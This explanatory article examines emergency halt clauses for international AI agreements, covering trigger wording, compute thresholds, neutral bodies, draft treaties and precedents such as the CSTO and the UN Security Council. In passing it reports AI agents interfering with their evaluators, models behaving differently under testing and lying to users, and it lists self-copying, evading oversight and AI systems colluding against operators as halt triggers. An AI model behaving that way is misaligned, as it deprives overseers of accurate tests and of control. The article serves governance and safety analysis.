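# Trigger Conditions and Neutral Decision Bodies for Emergency Halts in International AI Agreements

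## What an emergency halt clause contains and where AI agreements stand

In proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), an emergency halt is a binding order to stop training, deploying or running an AI system, or a whole class of systems, because of an urgent danger. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published several draft treaties that would let states or an international body issue such orders. No AI agreement in force appears to contain an emergency halt clause, so most of what is known about how such clauses work comes from comparable ones in older treaties on weapons, trade and disease.

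A state subject to a halt loses money and time, and possibly its lead in a technology that its armed forces want, while its rivals lose nothing and may well benefit. An agreement therefore has to specify the conditions for a halt and who decides whether they are met, and powerful states will care a great deal about both.

### The six parts of a halt clause

Suppose a handful of states sign an agreement with the following (invented) article:

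> If the Technical Panel finds that a model in training can copy itself onto outside computers without human help, the Council may, by a two-thirds vote, order the state concerned to stop the training run. The order takes effect at once and lapses after sixty days unless the Council renews it. The Council shall lift the order earlier if the Panel finds that the developer can reliably prevent such copying.

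Short as it is, the article has six working parts.

1. The *trigger condition* is the fact or judgement that the agreement requires before a halt may or must follow. Here it is the model's ability to copy itself. A trigger condition stated as a measurable value, such as an amount of computing, is a *threshold*. One stated in general words, such as "unacceptable risk", is a *broad standard*, and somebody has to settle its meaning when the time comes.
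2. The *fact-finder* establishes what happened or what a system can do, without deciding what follows. That is the Panel's job.
3. The *deciding body* is whoever brings the halt into force, in this case the Council.
4. The *measure ordered* is the stop itself. The article covers one training run. Another agreement might order a developer to withdraw a model from public use, or freeze every large training run in every member state.
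5. The *duration* is sixty days.
6. The *review* consists of the vote on renewal and the rule for lifting the order early. The circumstances that end or ease a halt are its *relaxation condition*.

Small changes in wording shift a lot of power. Because the article says "may" rather than "shall", the Council is free to do nothing after an alarming finding. Starting a halt takes a two-thirds vote, so no halt happens if the Council splits. This is the article's *default rule*, which determines what happens when the deciding body cannot agree. A drafter who feared deadlock could instead write a *provisional halt*, which starts as soon as the Panel makes its finding and lapses unless the Council confirms it within ten days. A drafter who distrusted both bodies could remove them and let each state decide for itself whether the condition holds, which would make the article a *self-judging clause*.

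### What there is to stop

A training run is the process that produces a model. Over weeks or months, software running on specialised chips, many thousands of them in the largest runs, adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its outputs better fit the training data. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that roughly matches or exceeds the capability of the best existing models. The term is awkward to use in a treaty because a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, as more capable models are built.

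Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the common kind of language model, a rule of thumb puts it at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Treaty drafters like this quantity because an inspector can estimate it before a run begins, from the chips and the planned running time. It measures effort, though, and danger only by proxy.

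A capability evaluation tests more directly what a model can do. Testers might give the model a computer network to break into, or ask it to plan a step in making a pathogen, and score the result. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because better prompting or tools might have brought the ability out, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former chair of the risk group of the international anti-money-laundering body, counts increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations among the warning signs of loss of control. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) cites a case from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them.

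How a halt is carried out also depends on whether the model is still being trained. A training run takes place in known buildings and uses a great deal of power, so stopping it means switching off machines at a small number of sites. A finished model is a file that can be copied, so if its developer has released it or a thief has taken it, an order to stop running it has to reach everyone who has a copy.

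### What an emergency halt is not

A standing ban forbids an activity from the day the agreement enters into force. A ban on training models above a certain size, for example, requires no emergency or finding of danger, only a way to catch violators. Many drafts combine such a ban with an emergency halt for unforeseen cases, and readers can easily confuse the two.

Companies also pause work voluntarily. Such a pause may be quick and sincere, but the company chooses the trigger, checks the facts, sets the length and can restart when a competitor pulls ahead. An emergency halt binds the developer's state, which must make the developer comply.

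Many arms-control treaties give a party the right to withdraw if it thinks extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. This right is a kind of self-judging emergency clause, but it frees the withdrawing state from obligations, whereas a halt places a new obligation on someone.

### Selective invocation

Selective invocation means treating like cases differently because of who is involved. A state may press for a halt against a rival over something it would tolerate at home, or block a halt when the dangerous system is its own or an ally's. For example, the Panel in the invented article might report self-copying in two models with the same test results, one from country A and one from country B. If the Council stops only B's run because A has more friends on the Council, it is being selective in both ways.

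It is difficult to prove that the deciding body wrongly withheld a halt. The target of an unfair order can dispute its text in public, but a withheld order may leave no document, and no finding either if the fact-finder was never let into the laboratory. An uneven count of halts across countries isn't enough to show selectivity, because if two countries train most of the frontier models, most of the justified halts will fall on them. Showing selectivity requires a comparable case that the deciding body treated differently.

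A government that regards its own technological lead as the remedy and its rival's models as the danger could easily read a vague trigger condition in its own favour, and officials' statements suggest that the temptation is real. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called his country's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyber operations, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week the US Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Both positions may be sound, but Beijing could make the same argument in reverse. Companies face a similar suspicion. Wagman writes that when the leaders of a race argue that it should slow, it is fair to ask whether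 their concern for safety also serves their competitive interests, although she thinks the events of 2026 have made that suspicion harder to maintain.

Treaty drafters have two main remedies. They can define the trigger condition so precisely that it leaves little room for judgement. They can also use a *neutral body*, meaning a fact-finding or deciding body in which no state with a stake in the outcome controls the members, money, information or mandate. The main question here is whether these remedies work, separately or together.

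### From the pause letter to treaty drafts

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The laboratories did not pause. The letter had no trigger condition in the sense used here, because it called for the pause to begin immediately.

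Treaty drafts followed within the year. One, published by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in November 2023, mainly proposed a standing ban on developing systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. Its emergency provisions were secondary and required the parties to develop and test response plans and to open new channels of communication.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. This commitment contains a trigger condition and a halt, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. The firm that finds the facts and decides whether to halt therefore also has a stake in the outcome.

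A 2025 proposal for a conditional AI safety treaty by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten would move that decision outside the company. Development above a compute threshold would require audits, overseen by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, so the trigger for a halt is a broad standard rather than the compute threshold. Later in 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, published a full draft agreement. It relies mainly on standing limits on training and gives the United States and China the leading role.

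Wagman's own proposal, from September 2026, concerns the trigger. She argues that restraint is rational for Washington or Beijing only if each has enough confidence that the other is also under restraint. The two governments will not soon agree on surveillance, censorship or military use, but she argues that they need to agree only on a short list of catastrophes that neither wants, including systems that replicate on their own, evade oversight or enable mass biological harm. The agreement should name early indicators of each, because halting only once the capability itself appears may be too late. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI performs autonomously and unusual jumps in computing use. If the indicators show danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause.

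She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks instead that cheating be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each side is better off complying. This is a plausible answer to the distrust between the two governments, but they would probably dispute what several of her indicators mean. For example, a jump in computing use can come from a reckless training run or a popular product.

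### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Governments have not got nearly as far. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (秦, 2026) reports that the United States and China first discussed AI within their trade consultations in September 2026, during the eighth round. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the AI talks. On 25 September the White House announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents, and the Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except that the American text refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese text refers to AI. A halt clause would need one definition of the systems it covers, but the two governments do not yet use the same term.

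The incident channel is the closest the two states have come to agreeing on an emergency mechanism. Bessent described it as a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. As of mid-November, the public documents did not define a reportable incident or specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel has none of the six parts above in any public form. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow and warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The channel could still become useful to a halt agreement, because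 a fact-finder has to hear of an incident before examining it.

Bessent raised expectations a little on 10 November by saying that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains that agreement, and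 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major.

The exchange due by November was scheduled for the 27th, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No news report has yet confirmed that it took place. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a standing duty, and a halt clause would still be some way off. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

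At the United Nations in the week of 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. This account comes from Aguirre (2026), *Statement*. Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute and writes as an advocate. He also demands a halt to the development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself, which every country would enact separately as a national ban.

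Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, and has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. China's foreign ministry said that China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and will also keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). So the two states whose consent a halt agreement needs most disagree on whether to negotiate one and where. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no other state is a party.

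The closest provision to an emergency halt clause in a signed treaty is probably Article 16 of the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state makes that assessment itself, for uses under its own jurisdiction, and the article gives nobody the power to order another state to stop.

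## Broad wording: "unacceptable risk", "threat to safety", "threat to the regime"

Unlike the Council of Europe convention, MIRI's draft agreement and the conditional treaty of 2025 would let technical bodies decide on emergency halts, but their trigger wording is just as broad. The drafters had reasons for choosing broad wording, and older treaties with similar language give some idea of its drawbacks.

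### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content the lawmaker settles in advance, from standards, whose content is settled after the event. A speed limit of 90 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that a rule usually takes more work to write, because the lawmaker has to find out beforehand which conduct is dangerous. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to guess what it will mean, and an adjudicator has to decide its meaning when a case arises. People are also more likely to behave as the lawmaker intended when they can easily look up a rule.

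Much then depends on how often somebody has to apply the text. If W is the cost of writing it, a the cost of applying it once and n the number of applications,

total cost = W + n × a,

and the rule is the cheaper choice once

n > (extra cost of writing the rule) ÷ (extra cost of each use of the standard).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a precise trigger takes eighteen months to negotiate and a broad one takes six, but that each application takes a week under the precise text and two months under the broad one. The precise text then adds 12 months of negotiation and saves about 1.75 months per application, so it takes less time overall from the seventh application onward (12 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 6.9).

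The value of n is larger than the number of emergency halts, because every developer planning a large training run has to ask whether the trigger would apply to it, and so does every inspector who sees something odd. Broad wording could therefore be the worse choice even though few people expect seven halts in the life of an agreement. The two months of argument would also fall during an emergency, when there isn't time for them.

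Rules and standards also go wrong in different ways. A speed limit covers too much when it catches a careful driver on an empty road, and too little when it permits 85 km/h in fog. A standard can fit both cases, but only if the person applying it is well informed and fair. Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how simple a law is, since a longer rule with provisions for fog and empty roads would fit better and still be a rule. With AI, nobody yet knows what all the provisions should be. Kaplow's comparison also concerns cost and information, whereas between rival states the main worry is an adjudicator biased against one side.

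### Vagueness, ambiguity and discretion

A vague word has unclear boundaries. Most people would call a model that can design a new pathogen "worrisome" and would not call a spell-checker that, but they would disagree about many models in between. An ambiguous phrase has two meanings, and a reader has to choose one before applying it. Delegated discretion concerns who decides. If a body may pause a training run until it considers the run safe, the outcome depends on the body's judgment even though the wording is clear.

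Drafters can narrow a vague word with examples or a number and replace an ambiguous phrase, but neither change does much to limit discretion. To limit discretion, they have to specify who decides, on what evidence, and who can overrule the decision.

### "Worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors"

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft agreement. Under Article IV of the draft, the Coalition Technical Body, an international staff, may pause a training run or a whole class of runs if monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the Body deems it safe to continue.

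A reader can predict a fair amount from this clause. It applies to runs that the Body monitors, mainly those between 10²² FLOP, where reporting starts, and 10²⁴ FLOP, where a standing ban starts. The developer knows who can stop the run and where the evidence will come from. Every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto the Body's decisions, so either country could cancel a pause.

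The reader cannot predict which results would lead to a pause. Scher and colleagues give no list of capabilities and no degree of danger, and the only standard of proof is the word "indicates". Two laboratories with identical results could get different decisions without anyone violating the text. The word "behaviors" widens the clause further. Scher and colleagues write elsewhere that current models already exploit unintended solutions to their tasks and lie to users, against their developers' best efforts. If the smaller models in the monitored range do the same, the Body would have grounds to stop almost every run and would have to choose which ones to stop. The "class" of runs is also unclear, since it might mean every run that uses a certain technique or every run by a certain company.

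The same phrase appears in a web version, *Article IV* on the site If Anyone Builds It, but with different rules for approving runs and sharing information. There, a run counts as approved if the agency in charge, the ISIA, neither responds nor asks for more time within thirty days, and the ISIA keeps what it learns about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. In the 2025 paper, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a monitored run in writing before it starts, and the Body passes its information to both governments. In practice, technical staff would decide what counts as "worrisome" under the web version, while under the paper the decision would depend much more on the concerns of the American and Chinese governments.

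### "Inaction poses a security risk"

Article III of the 2025 draft contains a second emergency power. The Director-General, who heads the Body, may immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research "in the case where inaction poses a security risk". The changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. This is in effect a power to halt, because lowering a threshold makes runs illegal that were legal the day before.

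The clause specifies which official can act, with what tools and for how long, but its trigger excludes very little. Inaction nearly always poses some risk, and no word such as "grave" or "imminent" sets a minimum. It is also unclear whether the security that counts is humanity's, one member state's or that of the Body's own secrets. Because the clause covers "changes" in general, a Director-General could even use it to raise a limit, for example if a member under cyberattack wanted a stronger model for its defence.

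A thirty-day change made because of "a security risk" could turn a lawful training run into a possible target for sabotage or military strikes. Under Article II, the parties assume that unauthorised development beyond the limits in Article IV aims at superintelligence. Under Article XII, credible evidence of that aim can justify such attacks as a last resort. Scher and colleagues require any attack to be necessary and proportionate and have the Council review it, but the review may well come after the attack.

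### "Unacceptable risk"

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes the conditional treaty. The states parties would have to pause development of a model above the compute threshold if the government AI safety institutes determined that it posed "unacceptable risk". This wording makes clear which models are eligible and who judges them. The risk may come from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. Harm to the labour market would presumably not count, because the paper excludes such systemic risks.

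Thequalifier "unacceptable" does not specify how much risk is too much. Calling a risk unacceptable involves estimating how likely the harm is and deciding whether the benefits are worth it, and people who agree on the estimate can disagree on the decision. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They also cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and his company went on building frontier models. Governments would differ in the same way. One that expects to win a race gains more from running a given risk than one that expects to lose, so the two could set different limits even if they shared every test result.

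There is also a gap between two neighbouring sentences in the proposal. Under the first, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while under the second, the duty to pause arises if they determine that it does. An institute that is unsure has not met the first condition but has no basis for a pause under the second. This will be the usual case, because Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe evaluation as an immature science and quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

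Researchers disagree about who should bear this uncertainty. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, while Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show danger. He recommends tests that would settle the matter for the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

Scholefield and colleagues suggest that the institutes could narrow the phrase by requiring a safety case, a structured argument that a risk stays below a stated number. Their example comes from nuclear power, where the US regulator set a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. Engineers can estimate that probability from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on loss of control over an AI system.

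### The case for broad words

In their notes on Article IV, Scher and colleagues favour numerical caps partly because such caps prevent disputes over qualitative language. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Their draft therefore uses numbers for its standing limits and broad wording for emergencies. This division is sensible if most emergencies will be surprises.

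Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2023 list of nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception and self-proliferation. The list is good, but it omits separate AI systems cooperating against their operators. If a treaty had adopted it as a closed list, the deciding body would have had no power to act on that danger until the members amended the text, which can take years.

Precise definitions also help people who want to evade them. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spell-checkers. They keep it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards methods it doesn't cover. Broad wording also has a deterrent effect, since a developer who doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay well away from it. With a technology that might cause a catastrophe, that caution could be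 worth the lost business.

Broad wording may also be the only wording that rivals will sign. The United States and China do not yet agree on a name for the technology, but both could probably accept "unacceptable risk" fairly soon. A list of forbidden capabilities would be harder to negotiate because the talks would press each country to reveal what it is building and what it fears. Their disagreement would return later, but by then they would have a decision body, a procedure and some practice in using them.

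### The case against

Broad wording postpones the argument over what should trigger a halt until an alarming model has appeared, when the parties are least likely to be fair. During negotiations, no state knows for certain whose laboratory will produce the first such model, so each has some reason to want a fair trigger. Once the model exists, everyone knows who would lose from a halt.

Broad wording also makes selective invocation harder to prove, because under a word like "worrisome", almost any difference between two models can be given as the reason for treating them differently. A published test doesn't guarantee equal treatment, but it lets outsiders see when two models got the same score.

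Vague powers can also go unused. A Director-General who wants to stop a superpower's training run needs a reason that is easy to defend, and "the model met the test for a halt in Annex 2" is easier to defend than "we found it worrisome". Under MIRI's draft, that superpower could veto the order and, since the Council decides by consensus, block the Director-General's second term.

These objections outweigh the arguments for broad wording if the deciding body is biased, but not if states trust it. Security treaties give some evidence of how governments behave under broad triggers.

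### Two meanings of "regime"

"Threat to the regime" is ambiguous as well as vague. In international law, a regime is the set of rules, bodies and monitoring that a treaty creates, but in ordinary political speech the word means a government, usually one the speaker disapproves of. Scher and colleagues use both senses. They want to restrict research that would undermine the "governance regime", meaning their agreement, and they forbid states to use protective actions as a pretext for "regime change".

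The two readings of "regime" would cover different cases. Suppose a laboratory found a way to train powerful models on a few ordinary computers. Its first model might be harmless, but the method would threaten the treaty regime because inspectors find large training runs by tracking specialised chips. If protesters used a foreign model to write leaflets and evade the police, the treaty regime would be in no danger, but a nervous government could say that its own regime was, and ask for a halt. A Chinese text would make clear which meaning applied, since Chinese has different words for a government's rule and an international arrangement, but an English text beside it could stay ambiguous.

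Drafters who mean "threat to the verification system" can write that instead of "threat to the regime". "Regime" can also mean a government, and governments have stretched security clauses a long way to protect a fellow government.

### Kazakhstan and Armenia

The Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO) is a military alliance that in 2022 consisted of Russia, Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The official English text of its *Collective Security Treaty* (2012) has a broad trigger and a narrower one. Under Article 2, a "menace to safety, stability, territorial integrity and sovereignty" of a member obliges the others to consult immediately and work out measures of assistance. Article 4 covers aggression, defined as an armed attack that menaces the same four things, and obliges the other members to provide immediate help, including military help, if the victim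 requests it. In both cases, the heads of the member states decide on the use of force.

The members added "stability" to Article 2 in December 2010, half a year after the alliance declined to send troops during ethnic violence in southern Kyrgyzstan. The 1992 version, published by the United Nations, refers only to threats to security, territorial integrity and sovereignty. A country's own citizens can threaten stability more easily than the other three.

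In early January 2022, protests over fuel prices spread across Kazakhstan and turned violent, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked the CSTO for help. On 6 January the alliance decided to send peacekeepers for a limited period. Its chair, Armenian prime minister Nikol Pashinyan, cited Article 4 and said there were threats to Kazakhstan's national security and sovereignty, partly from "external interference" (Prime Minister of Armenia, *CSTO to send collective peacekeeping forces to Kazakhstan*, 2022). In remarks published by Armedia, he also spoke of a threat to stability and cited the alliance's charter and peacekeeping agreement as further grounds. Armenia told the OSCE, a European security organisation, that the troops were there only to protect strategic sites and critical infrastructure, and blamed terrorist fighters for the crisis. The troops began to leave on 13 January (President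 of the Republic of Kazakhstan, *Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had telephone conversations with the leaders*, 2022).

No foreign army had crossed the border, and Pashinyan's announcement named no attacking state, so to fit Article 4 the leaders had to treat unrest with alleged foreign involvement as an armed attack. According to Armenpress' *Pashinyan rules out the involvement of CSTO forces*, he was asked on 24 January whether any Armenian government could now use CSTO forces to put down an uprising on the same grounds. He ruled it out, citing his own government's handling of the turmoil after Armenia lost a war with Azerbaijan in November 2020. This was a promise about his own conduct and did not settle what the treaty allows.

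Armenia's own requests had gone badly. Russia and the CSTO refused to help during the 2020 war because the fighting was on Azerbaijan's internationally recognised territory, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *A paper tiger in the Caucasus*. On 13 May 2021, Pashinyan requested consultations under Article 2 over an alleged incursion by Azerbaijani troops into two Armenian provinces, commonspace.eu reported in *CSTO head expresses serious concern at Armenia-Azerbaijan border situation*. The allies consulted, but on 3 July the alliance's secretary general, Stanislav Zas, called the matter a "border incident". He said the alliance uses its capacity only in the event of aggression or invasion, and that there had been no shooting or casualties, TASS reported. Armenia's Security Council secretary replied that it was more than an incident because the soldiers had stayed on Armenian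 territory for a long time, according to *Armenia Security Council chief counters CSTO border "incident" stance* (2021). Pashinyan later said Armenia had also been told that the border was not demarcated, according to Caucasus Watch's *Armenian Prime Minister Declines CSTO Peacekeeping Exercises in Republic of Armenia*.

In September 2022 the attack was harder to dispute. Armenia said that Azerbaijani forces had entered its territory in several directions and damaged power, water and gas lines, according to Armenpress. Armenpress' *Armenia asked CSTO for military support to restore territorial integrity* reports that Armenia invoked Article 4 and asked for military support to restore its territory. The alliance's governing council held an extraordinary session on 13 September, according to the CSTO (2022), and sent a monitoring mission to assess the situation and draft proposals for de-escalation,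 The Moscow Times (2022) reported. The alliance sent no troops. Asbarez's *CSTO Confident About Armenian Assistance Declaration* reports that Zas defended the response as swift and noted that the first monitors had landed in Yerevan about a day later. When the leaders discussed the mission's findings in October, Pashinyan said that they accurately showed an invasion of Armenian territory, but he was still asking for a clear political assessment of it, according to Armenpress.

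Zas's 2021 test required aggression or an invasion. Six months later, the alliance sent troops to Kazakhstan, which no state had invaded. Eight months after that, it sent monitors to Armenia, which Azerbaijan had invaded. The cases differ in ways that matter, although together they look like selective invocation. Guarding buildings in Kazakhstan at its president's request carried little risk, whereas defending Armenia could have meant war with Azerbaijan while Russia was already fighting in Ukraine. In 2021, Armenia asked for consultations and got them. The unmarked border also gave the allies a factual excuse, at least in 2021.

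Those differences explain why the allies preferred one case to the other, but none of them, except perhaps the border, comes from the text of Article 4. The wording did make the choice easy to defend. The word "stability" helped the leaders treat a riot as an armed attack, and the lack of any test for an armed attack let them call an incursion an incident. A tighter definition would have made these positions more embarrassing, but it probably wouldn't have led Russia to send soldiers to fight Azerbaijan.

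### The African Union's "legitimate order"

The African Union's founding act of 2000 gives it a right to intervene in a member state in grave circumstances, namely war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. An amending protocol of 2003 would add "a serious threat to legitimate order", on the recommendation of the Union's Peace and Security Council. On paper, the Union would not need a request from the government concerned, unlike the CSTO under Article 4.

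The original three grounds are crimes defined in international law. "Legitimate order" has no such definition and can mean either the government in office or the constitution that the government is supposed to obey. If a president cancels an election and crowds protest in the streets, the threat is the crowds under the first reading and the president under the second. The protocol needs ratification by two thirds of the member states and had not reached that number two decades later, so there is no practice to show which reading would be used.

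The Union has used a narrower trigger. Article 30 of its founding act bars governments that come to power by unconstitutional means from taking part in its activities. How a government took office is much easier to establish than a threat to order. Even so, the Union suspended Mali after its coups of 2020 and 2021 but did not suspend Chad in 2021, when a military council took power after the president's death and set the constitution aside. The narrower wording did not prevent this uneven treatment, but it made it easy for critics to compare the two cases.

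### "Threat to the peace" and the definition of aggression

The most powerful broad trigger in force is Article 39 of the UN Charter. If the Security Council determines that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", it can impose sanctions or authorize military force. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, some delegations wanted to define aggression in the Charter. The majority declined, partly because they thought no list could cover every future case.

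The Council has since applied "threat to the peace" to situations the drafters probably did not have in mind: white minority rule in Southern Rhodesia in 1966, the human disaster of Somalia's civil war in 1992, and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014. These cases are good evidence that broad wording can cover unforeseen situations. Broad wording also leaves the Council free to find no threat, which it often does when a permanent member would veto the finding.

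Governments began trying to define aggression under the League of Nations in the 1920s. The UN then set up four special committees before the General Assembly adopted a definition by consensus in December 1974. The definition describes aggression as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, and lists examples such as invasion, bombardment and blockade.

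Two of its articles leave the decision to the Security Council. Under Article 2, the first use of force in breach of the Charter is evidence of aggression on its face, but the Council may conclude otherwise in light of the circumstances, including how grave the act was. Under Article 4, the Council may find that acts not on the list are also aggression. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, which plainly fit the first example on the list, the Council's resolution that day called the invasion a breach of international peace and security rather than aggression. This wording did not weaken the response, because any of the three findings in Article 39 of the Charter would have given the Council the same powers.

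The definition has had more influence outside the Council. The International Court of Justice relied on part of it in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, and in 2010 the members of the International Criminal Court copied its list of acts into their definition of the crime of aggression. A list of examples in an AI agreement could be useful in a similar way. Even if the deciding body were free to depart from the list, a state that objected to a halt, or to the lack of one, could point to the example the body had ignored.

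## Measurable triggers: computing power, capabilities and incidents

With a list of examples, like the one in the UN's definition of aggression, someone must still decide whether a new case resembles those listed. A numerical threshold requires less judgment, provided that someone can measure the quantity. For AI, the threshold could apply to the computing power used to train a model, the model's capabilities, or the harm and near-harm it has caused. Inspectors can estimate computing power before training starts, but it is the least informative of the three about danger. They can test capabilities only once there is a model to test, and they can use incidents only after something has gone wrong.

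### Limits on training compute

MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and it requires training runs above 10²² FLOP to be reported. Post-training is further training of an existing model, and the draft applies the term to all training of models older than the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of them for anyone to download, so the agreement can't stop people from using them, but it can try to stop large modifications.

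The developer's state supplies the first measurement in a report containing the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors check the code at the facility. Article IV requires a state that discovers a run above the limits to report it and stop it, and the run can resume only if the Coalition Technical Body approves. This is the most mechanical halt in the draft, because it doesn't require anyone to judge the model dangerous and it stays in force if the Body does nothing.

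A FLOP threshold is fairly easy to define and measure, and it avoids quarrels over wording and the need to predict a model's abilities. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their own ceiling a little below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They expect models under 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and they want a margin in case algorithms improve.

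Other texts use very different numbers. The table compares the MIRI draft with Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the EU's AI Act, and three proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, which come from Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI.

| Text | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ | The developer must show that it follows safety rules |
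| Miotti | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Reporting, approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²³, post-training only | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban without exceptions |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | The developer needs a licence |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Test results determine whether development may go on |
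| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for the developer |

A company that trained a model with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP would violate the first two drafts and Bilge's, but in the EU it would mainly face more obligations. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

The unit of computing power also needs a careful definition. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so developers use them in training. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so, read literally, a run that uses only 8-bit numbers counts as zero. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either all the operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

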